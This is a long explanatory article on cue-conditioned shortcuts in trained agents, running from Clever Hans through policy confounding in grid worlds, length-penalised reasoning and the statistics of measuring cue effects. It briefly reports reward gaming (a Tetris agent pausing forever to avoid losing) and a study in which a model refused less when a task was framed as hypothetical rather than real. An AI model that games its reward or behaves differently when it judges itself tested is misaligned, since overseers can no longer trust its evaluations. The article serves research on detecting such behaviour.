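# Cue-conditioned shortcuts in trained agents: how they arise, how to detect them and why they make behaviour look inconsistent

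## What a cue-conditioned shortcut is

A cue-conditioned shortcut is a learned behaviour in which a trained system responds to some signal in its input with a particular action, without doing the reasoning the task calls for. It can form when the signal has predicted the rewarded action during training. The system may still do the task properly whenever the signal is missing, so a person who doesn't know about the signal sees it treat nearly identical inputs differently and calls it erratic. The systems discussed here play games, control robots or answer in text.

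In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that answered sums, spelled words and gave dates by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen under the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery. *Clever Hans*, by Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst, describes the tests that explained the performance. Hans read number cards correctly 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number, and 8% of the time when nobody else present could see the card. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that no human knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer. With large blinders on, he was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not.

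Hans was responding to changes in the questioner's posture. Questioners involuntarily leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, which set him tapping, and gave a tiny upward jerk of the head at the right count, which stopped him. Pfungst then deliberately gave the stop signal at the wrong moment. He asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. When the head-jerk came a fraction late, Hans added a tap or seemed to hesitate over one, and his admirers had taken this inconsistency for a sign of thought.

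Pfungst also nearly missed the effect because of poor equipment. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, nobody could tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. If Pfungst had counted them as "not seen", he would have concluded that the horse needed no visual sign.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent here is a trained system that chooses actions or answers from what it observes. Its policy is the rule, stored in the network's weights, that gives the probability of each action for each input. In the basic loop described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state before the policy picks again. A reward is a number that scores an action in a given situation. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that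 adjust a policy to maximise the expected sum of rewards. The learner tries actions without being told which is right, and training makes the ones that brought more reward more likely.

The same description fits a language model that works in steps. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats such a model as a policy inside a decision loop, where it plans, calls tools and keeps a memory. Under this description, an action can be a joystick move, a motor command, a web search or a final answer.

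The reward usually depends only on the agent's actions, not on how the network produced them. If relying on a cue and doing a proper calculation lead to the same actions throughout training, both receive the same reward.

### The definition

A cue is a feature of the input that predicted the rewarded action in training but does not determine the right action for the task. In the video game Pong, for example, an agent can move its paddle based on where its opponent's paddle is instead of where the ball is. A general procedure works out the action from the features that do determine it, so it still works when the cue is absent or misleading.

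Take an invented customer-service agent that must approve or refuse refunds by checking the purchase date against a 30-day limit. In training, most messages with the footer "sent from the app" happened to come from recent buyers, whose refunds were due. The agent has a cue-conditioned shortcut if three things are true:

1. The cue changes the action. The agent refuses a refund on a 90-day-old purchase, and approves it when someone adds the footer.
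2. The right action does not depend on the cue. The refund rule concerns dates, and the footer has no bearing on it.
3. The general procedure is not what produced the action. The agent can compare dates, and does so on messages without the footer, but the comparison did not decide this case.

An outsider can check the footer's effect by editing messages and its relevance by reading the refund rule. Establishing whether the date comparison decided the case takes the most work, because that is a claim about what happens inside the network.

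A short formula puts the idea in numbers:

P(action | x, c) = g(c) S(action | c) + (1 − g(c)) G(action | x)

Here x stands for the features that matter to the task (the purchase date) and c for the state of the cue (footer present or absent). P is the probability that the agent takes a given action. S, which depends only on c, is the probability that the shortcut gives to that action, and G, which depends only on x, is the probability that the general procedure gives to it. The gate g(c) is the probability that the agent uses the shortcut rather than the general procedure.

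Suppose that g is 0.8 with the footer and 0 without it, the shortcut always approves, and the general procedure is right 95% of the time. On old purchases without the footer, the agent correctly refuses 95% of requests. With the footer, it refuses 0.2 × 0.95, or 19%. The agent has learned the rule quite well but often doesn't apply it when the footer is present. A manager who looks at a pile of old purchases, half of them with the footer, sees 57% correct refusals and may well decide that the agent has only half learned the rule.

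Recent purchases look different. Without the footer the agent approves 95% of them, and with it 99%, so the same shortcut now passes for a small gain in accuracy. In general, if g is zero without the cue, adding the cue changes the probability of an action by

g(c) × [S(action | c) − G(action | x)]

That comes to 0.8 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.76 for approving old purchases and 0.8 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.04 for approving recent ones. Even a strong shortcut has little visible effect when the cue and the task call for the same action, so a useful test has to include cases where they call for different actions.

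The formula simplifies by treating the agent as choosing at random between two separate routes. A real network may blend them, since the footer and the date can both affect the same internal quantities, whose sum determines the decision. The gate may also vary with the task, opening wider when the date is hard to find in the message. In addition, a single approval rate isn't enough to determine g. The agent above approves 81% of old purchases that carry the footer, but so would an agent that always follows the cue and whose shortcut approves only 81% of the time. Varying the purchase date while keeping the footer distinguishes the two, because an agent that always follows the cue approves old and recent purchases at the same rate.

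### What resembles a shortcut

Several other things draw the same complaint of inconsistency, and they call for different remedies.

Sampling noise is the most ordinary cause of inconsistent answers. A language model usually picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt sent twice can get a yes and then a no. A cue can't explain the difference, because the input was identical.

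An agent may also give different answers because it is using relevant context properly. For example, a travel assistant should tell a user in London to drive on the left and a user in Paris to drive on the right, because the user's location determines which answer is correct.

A third possibility is that the agent lacks the ability altogether, and strictly speaking Clever Hans belongs here. Von Osten had taught him with a counting frame, but in eight trials with that frame, Hans failed every time the questioner did not know the number. He could not count, so he had no general procedure to skip. Without the cue, such an agent has no useful way to do the task, whereas the refund agent goes back to comparing dates.

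The case hardest to distinguish from a cue-conditioned shortcut is sound reasoning towards a wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports on an agent trained in CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still made its way competently to the end and missed the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) places the emphasis in such cases on a shortcut reward function, meaning a mistaken version of what earns reward, whereas other work deals with shortcut policies. The two overlap, since the end of the level predicted reward in training just as a cue does. The pattern of errors helps to tell them apart in practice, because the CoinRun agent tended towards the same wrong place wherever the coin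 was, whereas a cue-conditioned agent does the right thing until the cue appears.

### Shortcut learning, and what acting adds

The general concept comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped many separate failures under that name. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy experiment, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons on images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

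Ordinary testing misses such shortcuts. Machine-learning researchers usually split one pool of data at random into a training set and a test set, so any accidental correlation in the first also appears in the second. A rule based on shape and a rule based on location then get the same score. *Shortcuts*, a popular version by the same researchers in The Gradient, explains that both rules are valid solutions under that training set-up, and that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer the one a human would choose. Geirhos and colleagues also cite a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate. The detector did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

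A cue-conditioned shortcut is a narrower case of shortcut learning, in which an agent has a working procedure but skips it when the cue is present. The refund agent does this, whereas the star-and-moon network showed no sign of a shape rule to fall back on. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a maxim from animal psychology that we should not credit a machine with a high-level ability if shortcut learning is enough to explain its results. This is a sound guard against reading too much into impressive scores, but failure with the cue present does not show that the ability is missing. Only trials without the cue can settle whether the agent has it.

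Geirhos and colleagues discuss acting agents in one short passage, much of it about flaws in the reward itself, such as the one that led a program to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. But agents also face a problem that image classifiers don't, because their actions affect what they see next. Suppose an agent always collects a key before it walks past a red door. In its experience, seeing the red door then always coincides with having the key, but only because of its own routine. The agent may come to rely on the door as a cue and stop checking whether it has the key. This kind of misleading correlation is called policy confounding.

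A shortcut can also affect an intermediate step and leave the final result intact. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language-model agent may run a needless web search because of a tag in the prompt, ignore the results and still answer correctly. A reward for the final answer does little to correct this. It can rank a successful run above a failed one, as *TRACE* (2026) notes, but it does not distinguish useful tool calls from redundant ones within a run.

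### Looking inside, and the order of work

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property from these activations, such as whether the footer is present. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

Ablation means removing or neutralising part of the input or the network to see what depends on it. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several ways to ablate activations, including setting them to zero, to their average or to random values.

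*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes activation patching as overwriting some activations in one run with stored ones from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying an activation from the first run into the second moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that activation was sufficient to produce the change. For a shortcut, the natural inputs are a matched pair that differ only in the cue and have the same right answer.

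These tools come fairly late in an investigation. The investigator first searches the training data and the reward for features that could have predicted the rewarded action, then measures how often the agent's behaviour changes and how much of that is sampling noise. Next, the investigator adds, removes or swaps each suspected cue while keeping the task the same. These tests need no access to the weights, and they shorten the list of suspected cues before anyone looks inside the agent, where probes can detect many properties that don't influence its behaviour. After that, the investigator repairs the agent and retests it on fresh inputs with and without the cue, because a repair can suppress the shortcut on familiar examples and leave it working on others.

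## Training conditions that make a cue worth following

A cue gains its influence during training, so an investigator can start by asking which training runs would have made it useful. When following the cue earns the same reward as the general procedure, simplicity may determine which one the agent learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression, in which a complex rule takes more space to write down but may describe the data better. The theory predicts that a network switches from a simple spurious feature to a complex one only when the better predictions justify the extra complexity. If a simple cue is right in every training example, a complex feature cannot improve the predictions, so the theory predicts that the network will keep relying on the cue.

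An agent that acts may also learn to follow a cue because its own routine makes the cue more reliable in training than elsewhere, or because the reward penalises the reasoning that the cue makes unnecessary.

### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) named policy confounding in *Bad Habits* and built a small maze, the Frozen T-Maze, to demonstrate it. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then has to cross the maze from left to right and finish at the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for the matching goal, −1 for the other and −0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only in the first cell, so its network also receives a stack of past observations, which let it remember the colour.

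Training then goes roughly like this:

1. The agent wanders at first. It turns up in the top and bottom rows after either signal, so its location is a poor guide to the right goal and it needs the remembered colour.
2. It finds a short route to each goal. After a green signal it goes up and along the top, and after a purple one it goes down and along the bottom.
3. It keeps to these routes. From then on it is in the top row only when the signal was green, so its location identifies the right goal and it can forget the colour.

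The maze has other shortest routes, and the habit works only if the two that the agent settles on don't overlap.

The test adds ice to the middle of the maze, which makes an agent slip from the top row to the bottom or from the bottom to the top. Suppose the signal was green. The agent goes up and slips into the bottom row, where it is normally found only after a purple signal. It then carries on to the purple goal and loses a point. Someone who didn't know about the habit would see the agent obey a green signal in one episode and ignore it in the next. The agent could have walked the same route in the original maze.

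### When a routine confounds what the agent learns

In the formal account, the full state s is all the available information, which in this maze is the whole history of locations, actions and signals. The state representation Φ(s) is the part of that information the agent keeps for making decisions.

A representation Φ is Markov if, for every state s and action, Φ(s) predicts the reward and the next representation as well as s does. In the Frozen T-Maze, the smallest Markov representation consists of the initial signal and the current location. A policy-specific (or π-Markov) representation must meet this standard only for the states that the policy π visits and the actions it takes there. Once the agent keeps to its two routes, location alone is enough from the first step onwards.

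To express what is wrong with relying on location, Suau and colleagues borrow the do-operator from the study of causes. Observing that the agent is in a certain cell tells us something about how it got there. Writing do(cell) means placing it in that cell, so that we must consider every state that shares the location, including those the policy never visits. Policy π confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

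R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

where R^π is the reward, or if the same kind of inequality holds for what comes next:

Pr^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a)

Ignoring the step cost, the agent earns +1 whenever it reaches the green goal under the settled policy, because it goes there only after a green signal. If someone places the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward is +1 or −1, which averages ½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0 when the two signals are equally likely. The policy therefore makes the green goal look more valuable than it is on average.

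Theorem 1 in *Bad Habits* gives the general result that a policy has confounded its policy-specific representation if that representation needs only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, placing the agent in a state would give the same results as letting it arrive there, so the smaller representation would predict correctly in every state, visited or not, and would therefore be Markov. But removing any variables from a minimal Markov representation destroys the Markov property, so the smaller representation cannot be Markov.

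A routine can also make a wholly irrelevant variable useful. In another of their examples, an agent walks from a fixed start to a goal and can see a clock. Because it makes the same moves every time, each time on the clock corresponds to one position, and the agent can choose its moves by the time alone.

### Narrow experience

Suau and colleagues ran experiments in three grid worlds, the Frozen T-Maze, Key2Door and Diversion, and averaged the results over ten runs with different random seeds. Key2Door is a corridor with a key near the left end and a door at the right. The agent sees only its location and must remember whether it has collected the key. In training it always starts at the left, so it always has the key by the time it nears the door. In the test it starts at the second-to-last cell without the key. In Diversion the agent sees its column and row, so it has nothing to remember.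 Its usual route stays in the top row, and the test forces it into the bottom row.

The researchers compared two learning algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an on-policy method, so it learns only from what its current policy has just done. DQN (deep Q-network) stores past experiences in a buffer and keeps learning from them. In all three worlds, PPO's test scores rose at first and then fell, while its training scores stayed high. DQN still achieved the best possible scores in both training and testing long after its policy had settled.

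To find out why the test scores fell, the researchers gave the T-Maze network the same history twice, changing only the colour of the signal, and measured how much its action probabilities differed. Before training, the colour made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps it had a large effect in the top right cell. The effect there had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, but in the starting cell it kept growing.

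So the test score rises while the agent is learning the task, including what the signal means in places it will later stop visiting. The score falls once the agent settles on its routes. From then on, location and signal never disagree in the training episodes, so nothing corrects the network as it stops using the signal. At the top right cell the agent seems to have lost its general procedure altogether, whereas the refund agent described earlier could still compare dates. A copy of the network saved halfway through training may therefore cope better with a slip than the final one.

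DQN's advantage depended on the size of its replay buffer. With a buffer of 100,000 experiences, the T-Maze agent kept learning from its early exploration. With a buffer of 10,000, recent and nearly identical episodes filled the buffer, and the test score fell. Results were similar in the other two worlds. Random actions also helped. In the T-Maze, the small-buffer agent's test score recovered when it kept taking random actions 10% of the time until training ended, and PPO's test score stayed high when random actions replaced its own 20% of the time.

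Noise didn't help in Key2Door, probably because the agent still had the key almost every time it was by the door. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), a follow-up by one of the researchers, gives figures for a version of the corridor where the agent can see whether it has the key. At location 6, by the door, even an agent that moved entirely at random had the key 83% of the time. An agent that chose the better of its two moves 90% of the time had the key there 99.9% of the time. A perfect agent with 20% of its moves replaced by random ones would still choose the better move about 90% of the time, so the noise hardly weakens the correlation between being at location 6 and having the key.

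The follow-up also shows that on-policy learning need not lead to the habit. What matters is how the algorithm weights its experiences. A Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect after taking an action in a state, and the advantage is the Q-value minus the average value of all the states that the agent treats as the same. If Φ contains only the location, Suau shows that

advantage = (1 − share) × (Q-value − average Q-value of the alternatives)

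where "share" is how often that exact combination of state and action comes up among visits to the location. In Key2Door, moving right with the key at location 6 has a Q-value of 1 whatever the policy. Its advantage is 0.305 under random play and only 0.006 once the agent makes the better move 90% of the time. Moving right without the key has a Q-value of 0, but its advantage goes from −0.695 to −0.994. Advantages therefore shrink the lesson that the agent has already repeated many times and preserve the rare one that would break the habit.

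PPO agents that learned from advantages did well in the test versions of all three worlds, while those that learned from raw Q-values did badly. But most PPO software rescales the advantages in each batch of experience to a standard size, which cancels this benefit. The rescaled version failed in Key2Door, and Suau suspects that rescaling also caused the problem in the 2023 experiments. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but did little in the T-Maze.

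Confounding can also do harm before the agent has found a good policy. In a toy maze from *Deep SPI* (2025), the best move is up in one cell and right in another, similar cell. PPO's network came to represent the two as the same cell. The agent then got stuck on the best policy still available to it, which was to go right in both.

### When reasoning costs something

Remembering a colour costs the T-Maze agent no reward. Language models, however, use computing time for every token (a word or piece of a word) they write, and developers often include this in the reward. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form:

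reward = 1 − γL for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one

Here L is the length of the answer in tokens and γ is a small number. Suppose that the refund agent needs 400 tokens to check the dates and is then right 95% of the time, while approving when it sees the footer takes 20 tokens. If length doesn't affect the reward, the shortcut gets a higher average reward than checking only when it is right more than 95% of the time. With γ = 0.0005, checking gets an average reward of 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76. The shortcut gets 0.99 times the share of cases in which it is right, so it does better than checking once that share exceeds about 77%.

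A cost has this effect only if the general procedure incurs more of it than the shortcut does. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a more abstract charge, in which the agent maximises

expected reward − β × I(A; S)

I(A; S), the mutual information between states and actions, measures how much the agent's choice depends on its situation. In two small grid worlds with 50 seeds per setting, a larger β produced simpler policies that received less reward but also lost less of it when the layout suddenly changed. This penalty depends only on which actions the agent takes in which states, so a cue and a general procedure that lead to the same actions are penalised equally. A per-token penalty does distinguish them, because only the general procedure requires the tokens.

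Without a penalty for length, training can instead bring back something like the reasoning that a prompt was meant to switch off. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning at length first. They used the mode without this reasoning and did not penalise length. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, went from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens per answer, and its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 17% to 43%.

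A large per-token penalty can train a model to leave out reasoning it needs. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a run with a small Llama model in which the reward was reduced by 0.005 for every token, whether or not the answer was right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average answer shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. By that formula, the average reward on these problems still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21. Accuracy fell on all four test sets, which looks like a general loss of reasoning, with no sign that the model was following a particular cue.

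Other results are more encouraging. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with a plain length penalty. In the smallest model, it shortened answers at every level of difficulty, with mixed effects on accuracy. Accuracy rose on some questions that the model had solved only a quarter to half of the time, apparently because it had been abandoning correct solutions in its longer answers. In the 4-billion-parameter model, average length later gradually rose again, mostly because wrong answers got longer. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares ways of applying the penalty. Penalizing the whole answer cut the average length from 9,988 tokens to 5,146 with hardly any gain in accuracy. Penalizing the less important steps, combined with a reward for useful ones, cut it to 4,367 and gave the best accuracy of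 the variants tested.

A developer can also train the model to skip reasoning on some questions. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) added a small bonus to the reward for answers that skipped it. Training then favours skipping only where it lowers accuracy by less than the bonus. With a bonus of 0.05, for example, skipping would be favoured if accuracy fell from 90% to 88%, but not if it fell to 60%. During training, half of the sampled answers to each question began with reasoning and half without, so the two could be compared directly. Across three sets of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 53% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points.

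Models trained with two later methods also skipped reasoning more often on easier problems. In *When2Think* (2026), the share of answers with explicit reasoning rose from about 20% on the easiest level of the MATH-500 problem set to over 70% on the hardest. The model in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) skipped reasoning on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 questions and reasoned more often on harder competition problems.

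This is probably a sensible use of computation on average, but a model that judged difficulty by a phrase common in hard problems would produce much the same averages. The model also has to choose its mode in advance, with only the prompt to go on, which *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) points out is harder than deciding partway through whether to stop. That gives it a reason to rely on surface features of the prompt.

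The closest evidence of a cue-driven choice comes from *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026), which examined models fine-tuned on a mixture of direct solutions and solutions that backtrack to check their work. The models' choice of style correlated with irrelevant wording. They tended to answer directly on sums in unusual number bases, where checking helps, and to check their work on questions about capital cities, where checking lowers performance. Making an answer begin with "Okay" triggered the checking style and raised performance on the sums by up to 60%, so the models were able to check their work but weren't doing so. However, that first word is part of the model's own answer, so the intervention shows how early the choice is made but doesn't identify which feature of the question determines it.

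Nguyen and colleagues blame the training data, which show one way of solving a problem without the reason for choosing it. In a separate experiment, they trained models on equal numbers of solutions in prose and in code. Models given only one kind of solution per problem increasingly favoured a single style for any given new problem, while those given both kinds for every problem kept balanced preferences. A cue can also lead to too much reasoning. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) offers the hypothesis that models have learned to associate questions worded like familiar puzzles with complicated solutions.

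These studies show that penalising length reduces reasoning, sometimes appropriately and sometimes not. None of them shows that the penalty taught a model to skip its reasoning in response to an irrelevant cue. The arithmetic makes that a reasonable prediction, but testing it would require varying the cue and the task difficulty separately.

### Warning signs in a training run

An investigator with access to the training records can look for the following:

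- Some irrelevant feature nearly always accompanied the rewarded action. In the tool-use experiments by Yang and colleagues, cue-driven calls largely disappeared when the correlation fell below about 80%. The same applies to human demonstrations. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had mostly seen books pulled out horizontally against a white background. It did so even when another book lay on top, and succeeded 44% of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised this to 84%.
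- Every episode began in the same place, or the agent followed almost the same route by the end of training.
- The information that determines the right action appeared only once, early on, and the agent had to remember it.
- The algorithm learned only from recent behaviour, for instance through a small buffer or through PPO with rescaled advantages.
- Training continued long after the score had levelled off, and nobody tested earlier copies of the network away from the usual route.
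- The reward charged for tokens, time or memory at the same rate on easy and hard tasks.
- The agent had to choose how much to reason before it started, or its examples paired each type of problem with a single style of solution.

A training run can show several of these signs and still produce a sound agent. The theory of policy confounding is general, but its direct tests come from grid worlds that Suau and colleagues designed to expose the problem. These tests do not show how common it is in realistic settings, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex domains. The evidence from richer environments is indirect. Suau and colleagues cite earlier studies in which game-playing agents relied on the timer, background clouds or memorised sequences of moves, and simulated robots failed when they started from unfamiliar postures. Policy confounding would explain these failures, but the studies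 were not designed to test it.

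## Measuring inconsistency and separating it from chance

Training records can only give reason to suspect that an agent relies on a cue. The next step is to measure how much the agent's behaviour varies and how much of that variation chance can explain.

A hypothetical agent can search the web before it answers a question. It searches on 95% of the questions that carry a certain tag and on 5% of the rest. If half the questions carry the tag, it searches half the time. If the questions also come in random order, its choices look just like a series of coin tosses to an observer who cannot see the tag.

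Score a search as 1 and no search as 0. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The law of total variance splits this figure in two:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | c]) + E[Var(Y | c)]

Y is the outcome, c is the state of the cue and E means the average. The first term measures how far the average outcome moves when the cue changes. The two averages, 0.95 and 0.05, each lie 0.45 from the overall average of 0.5, so this term is 0.45² = 0.2025. The second term is the variance that remains once the cue is known, which is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 with or without the tag. The tag therefore explains 81% of the variance, whereas it would explain none for an agent that chose by coin toss.

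The percentage depends on how common the tag is. If only 10% of the questions carried it, the agent would search 14% of the time, the variance would be 0.1204, and the tag would explain 0.0729 of that, or 61%. The cue effect is 90 percentage points in both cases, so it is the better figure for comparing sets of questions.

This split requires knowing the cue, but repeating questions gives a useful hint without it. If we send the same question 20 times, a coin-tossing agent will search about 10 times, while the tag-following agent will search about 19 times or about once, depending on the question. Such a large difference between questions means that something in them must affect whether the agent searches, even if we don't yet know what it is.

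### Repeat, pair and count

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same law to language models' test scores. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another, equally good set would have given a different score. Averaging over 1,000 runs of the same ten questions reduces prediction noise but not data noise, because the score still depends on which ten questions were chosen.

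For a suspected cue, the measurement goes like this:

1. Run each input several times at the agent's normal settings. Lowering the randomness setting makes answers more repeatable, but it can also change how often the agent chooses each action.
2. Build matched pairs by adding or removing the cue and leaving the task alone.
3. Compute the flip rate, and compare it with the flip rate between two runs of an identical input.
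4. Count the flips in each direction. The share of pairs that flip towards the action when the cue is added, minus the share that flip away from it, equals the cue effect.
5. Put an interval on the difference within pairs, treating each question as one unit however many times it was run.

With one run per version, the search agent flips on 90.5% of matched pairs, compared with 9.5% when the same question is run twice. Adding the tag flips 90.25% of pairs towards searching and 0.25% away from it. Chance alone would produce about equal numbers of flips in each direction.

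Real effects are usually smaller. Suppose that among 400 pairs, 60 flip towards an action when the cue is added and 30 flip away. The flip rate is 22.5% and the cue effect is 7.5 points. Scoring each pair as +1, −1 or 0 gives a variance of 0.225 − 0.075² = 0.219, so the standard error is √(0.219/400), or 2.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 2.9 to 12.1 points. If the agent took the action on 50% of cued inputs and 42.5% of the others, treating the two sets of inputs as unrelated groups would give a wider interval, from about 0.6 to 14.4 points. A sign test uses only the 90 flips. If flips in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur about twice in a thousand times.

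Pairing results by problem and averaging repeated answers can make much smaller differences detectable. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half of them must differ by 11 percentage points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired test. Using both methods lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points for typical pairs of models. The same calculation applies to one agent tested with and without a cue.

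*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 2,587 matched pairs in which the same task was presented as real or as hypothetical. Presenting the task as hypothetical lowered the rate of firm refusals by 5.8 points, and about twice as many pairs switched from refusal to compliance as the reverse. In a control with identical prompts, the measured rates differed by 0.14 points on average and 0.83 at most, so noise in the testing set-up was far too small to explain the result.

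*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests language models as graders of other agents' tool use, found that one grader's overall score moved by at most 0.6 points across three randomness settings on 3,771 records. Changing the structure of the grading prompt moved it by more than 5 points, so chance did not cause that shift in the average. The size of the prompt's effect varied with the combination of grader and agent, and on hard queries so did its direction. The stable average across randomness settings is weaker evidence of low noise than it may seem, because individual verdicts could have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

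### When the averages look fine

A shortcut can disappear completely from a summary. The refund agent described earlier is right 95% of the time without the footer and, with it, on 99% of recent purchases and 19% of old ones. Now suppose that 95% of the messages with the footer concern recent purchases. Its accuracy on them is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.95

This is the same as its accuracy without the footer, because the small gain on many easy cases cancels the large loss on a few others. A manager who compares the two averages will find nothing wrong.

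The flip rate doesn't reveal the shortcut here either, because adding the footer to messages with this mix of purchases changes the decision in 9.5% of pairs, the same rate at which two runs of a message without the footer disagree. The direction of the flips does reveal it, since flips towards approval outnumber flips towards refusal by nine to one. Splitting the results by the right answer shows it more clearly, because the cue effect is far larger on old purchases.

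A low flip rate can have other causes. The investigator may have removed the wrong feature, or only one copy of the cue. The cue may also change only an intermediate step, such as a web search, which a comparison of final answers would miss. A cue can also change an agent's confidence without changing its answer. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) reports this effect from changing irrelevant numbers in physics problems.

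### False alarms

Some apparent flips come from the test, because an edit can change the task, for example when a typo turns 15 into 51 or a paraphrase drops a condition. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accepted an edit only if it kept the correct answer and all the information needed to reach it. A language model checked 100 examples of each combination of edit and question set, and three experts labelled a further 35 for each of the riskiest edits. Of the cases judged, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. In some fields a program can prove that an edit leaves the answer unchanged, and Mishra and colleagues used this approach for their physics problems.

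Faulty answer parsing can also make a model look inconsistent. A program that accepts only "B" may mark "The second option is correct" as wrong, so a prompt that encourages full sentences appears to lower accuracy. Some software takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its first word, instead of having it write an answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found that this letter differed from the written answer on up to a fifth of prompts.

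A model that prefers one answer letter can appear to respond to a cue. Suppose a model picks D on 40% of questions regardless of their content. A hint that names D will then seem to succeed at least 40% of the time, and shuffling the options will change which answer the model chooses. Subtracting how often the model picks D without the hint corrects the hint's apparent success rate, and using every letter as the hinted answer equally often helps avoid confusing the effect of a hint with that of a position. The preference can also hide a real effect, because a model that nearly always answers D appears to resist hints towards A, B and C. Gupta and colleagues encountered this problem in a model trained to ignore hints.

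### How much prompt sensitivity is real?

Researchers disagree about how much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six question sets with 12 prompt templates, which differed in wording and answer format. The study scored answers both with conventional methods, which matched text by fixed rules or compared the probabilities of the options, and with another language model as a judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the response, and decided whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

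On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models was also more stable under the judge, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. On the MATH problems, where the conventional scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, both methods gave a correlation of about 0.96. Crude scoring therefore seems to have caused the instability on the other sets, and a well-made parser can do as well as a judge.

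Hua and colleagues also asked people to grade 600 answers per question set, from 50 questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template on 73% of the questions overall, which they take as a sign of stability. On the other 27%, whether the answer was judged right depended on the template. Sampling noise does not explain this, because the models always output their most likely next word. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the verdict changed on 14% of the sampled questions, even though average accuracy on the full set barely moved. Better scoring removed most of the instability in average accuracy, but individual answers still varied a good deal between templates.

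Romanou and colleagues got less reassuring results when they tested six open models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions edited with changes such as typos, extra spaces, stray punctuation and paraphrases. They split the variance in correctness into a part due to differences in difficulty between questions and a part that appears when the same question changes form. The second part made up about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones.

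Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so these shares are upper limits, as they acknowledge. If an agent tossed a coin on every version of every question, their method would count almost all its variance as sensitivity to the prompt. They ran Claude with its randomness set to zero, which reduces the problem for that model.

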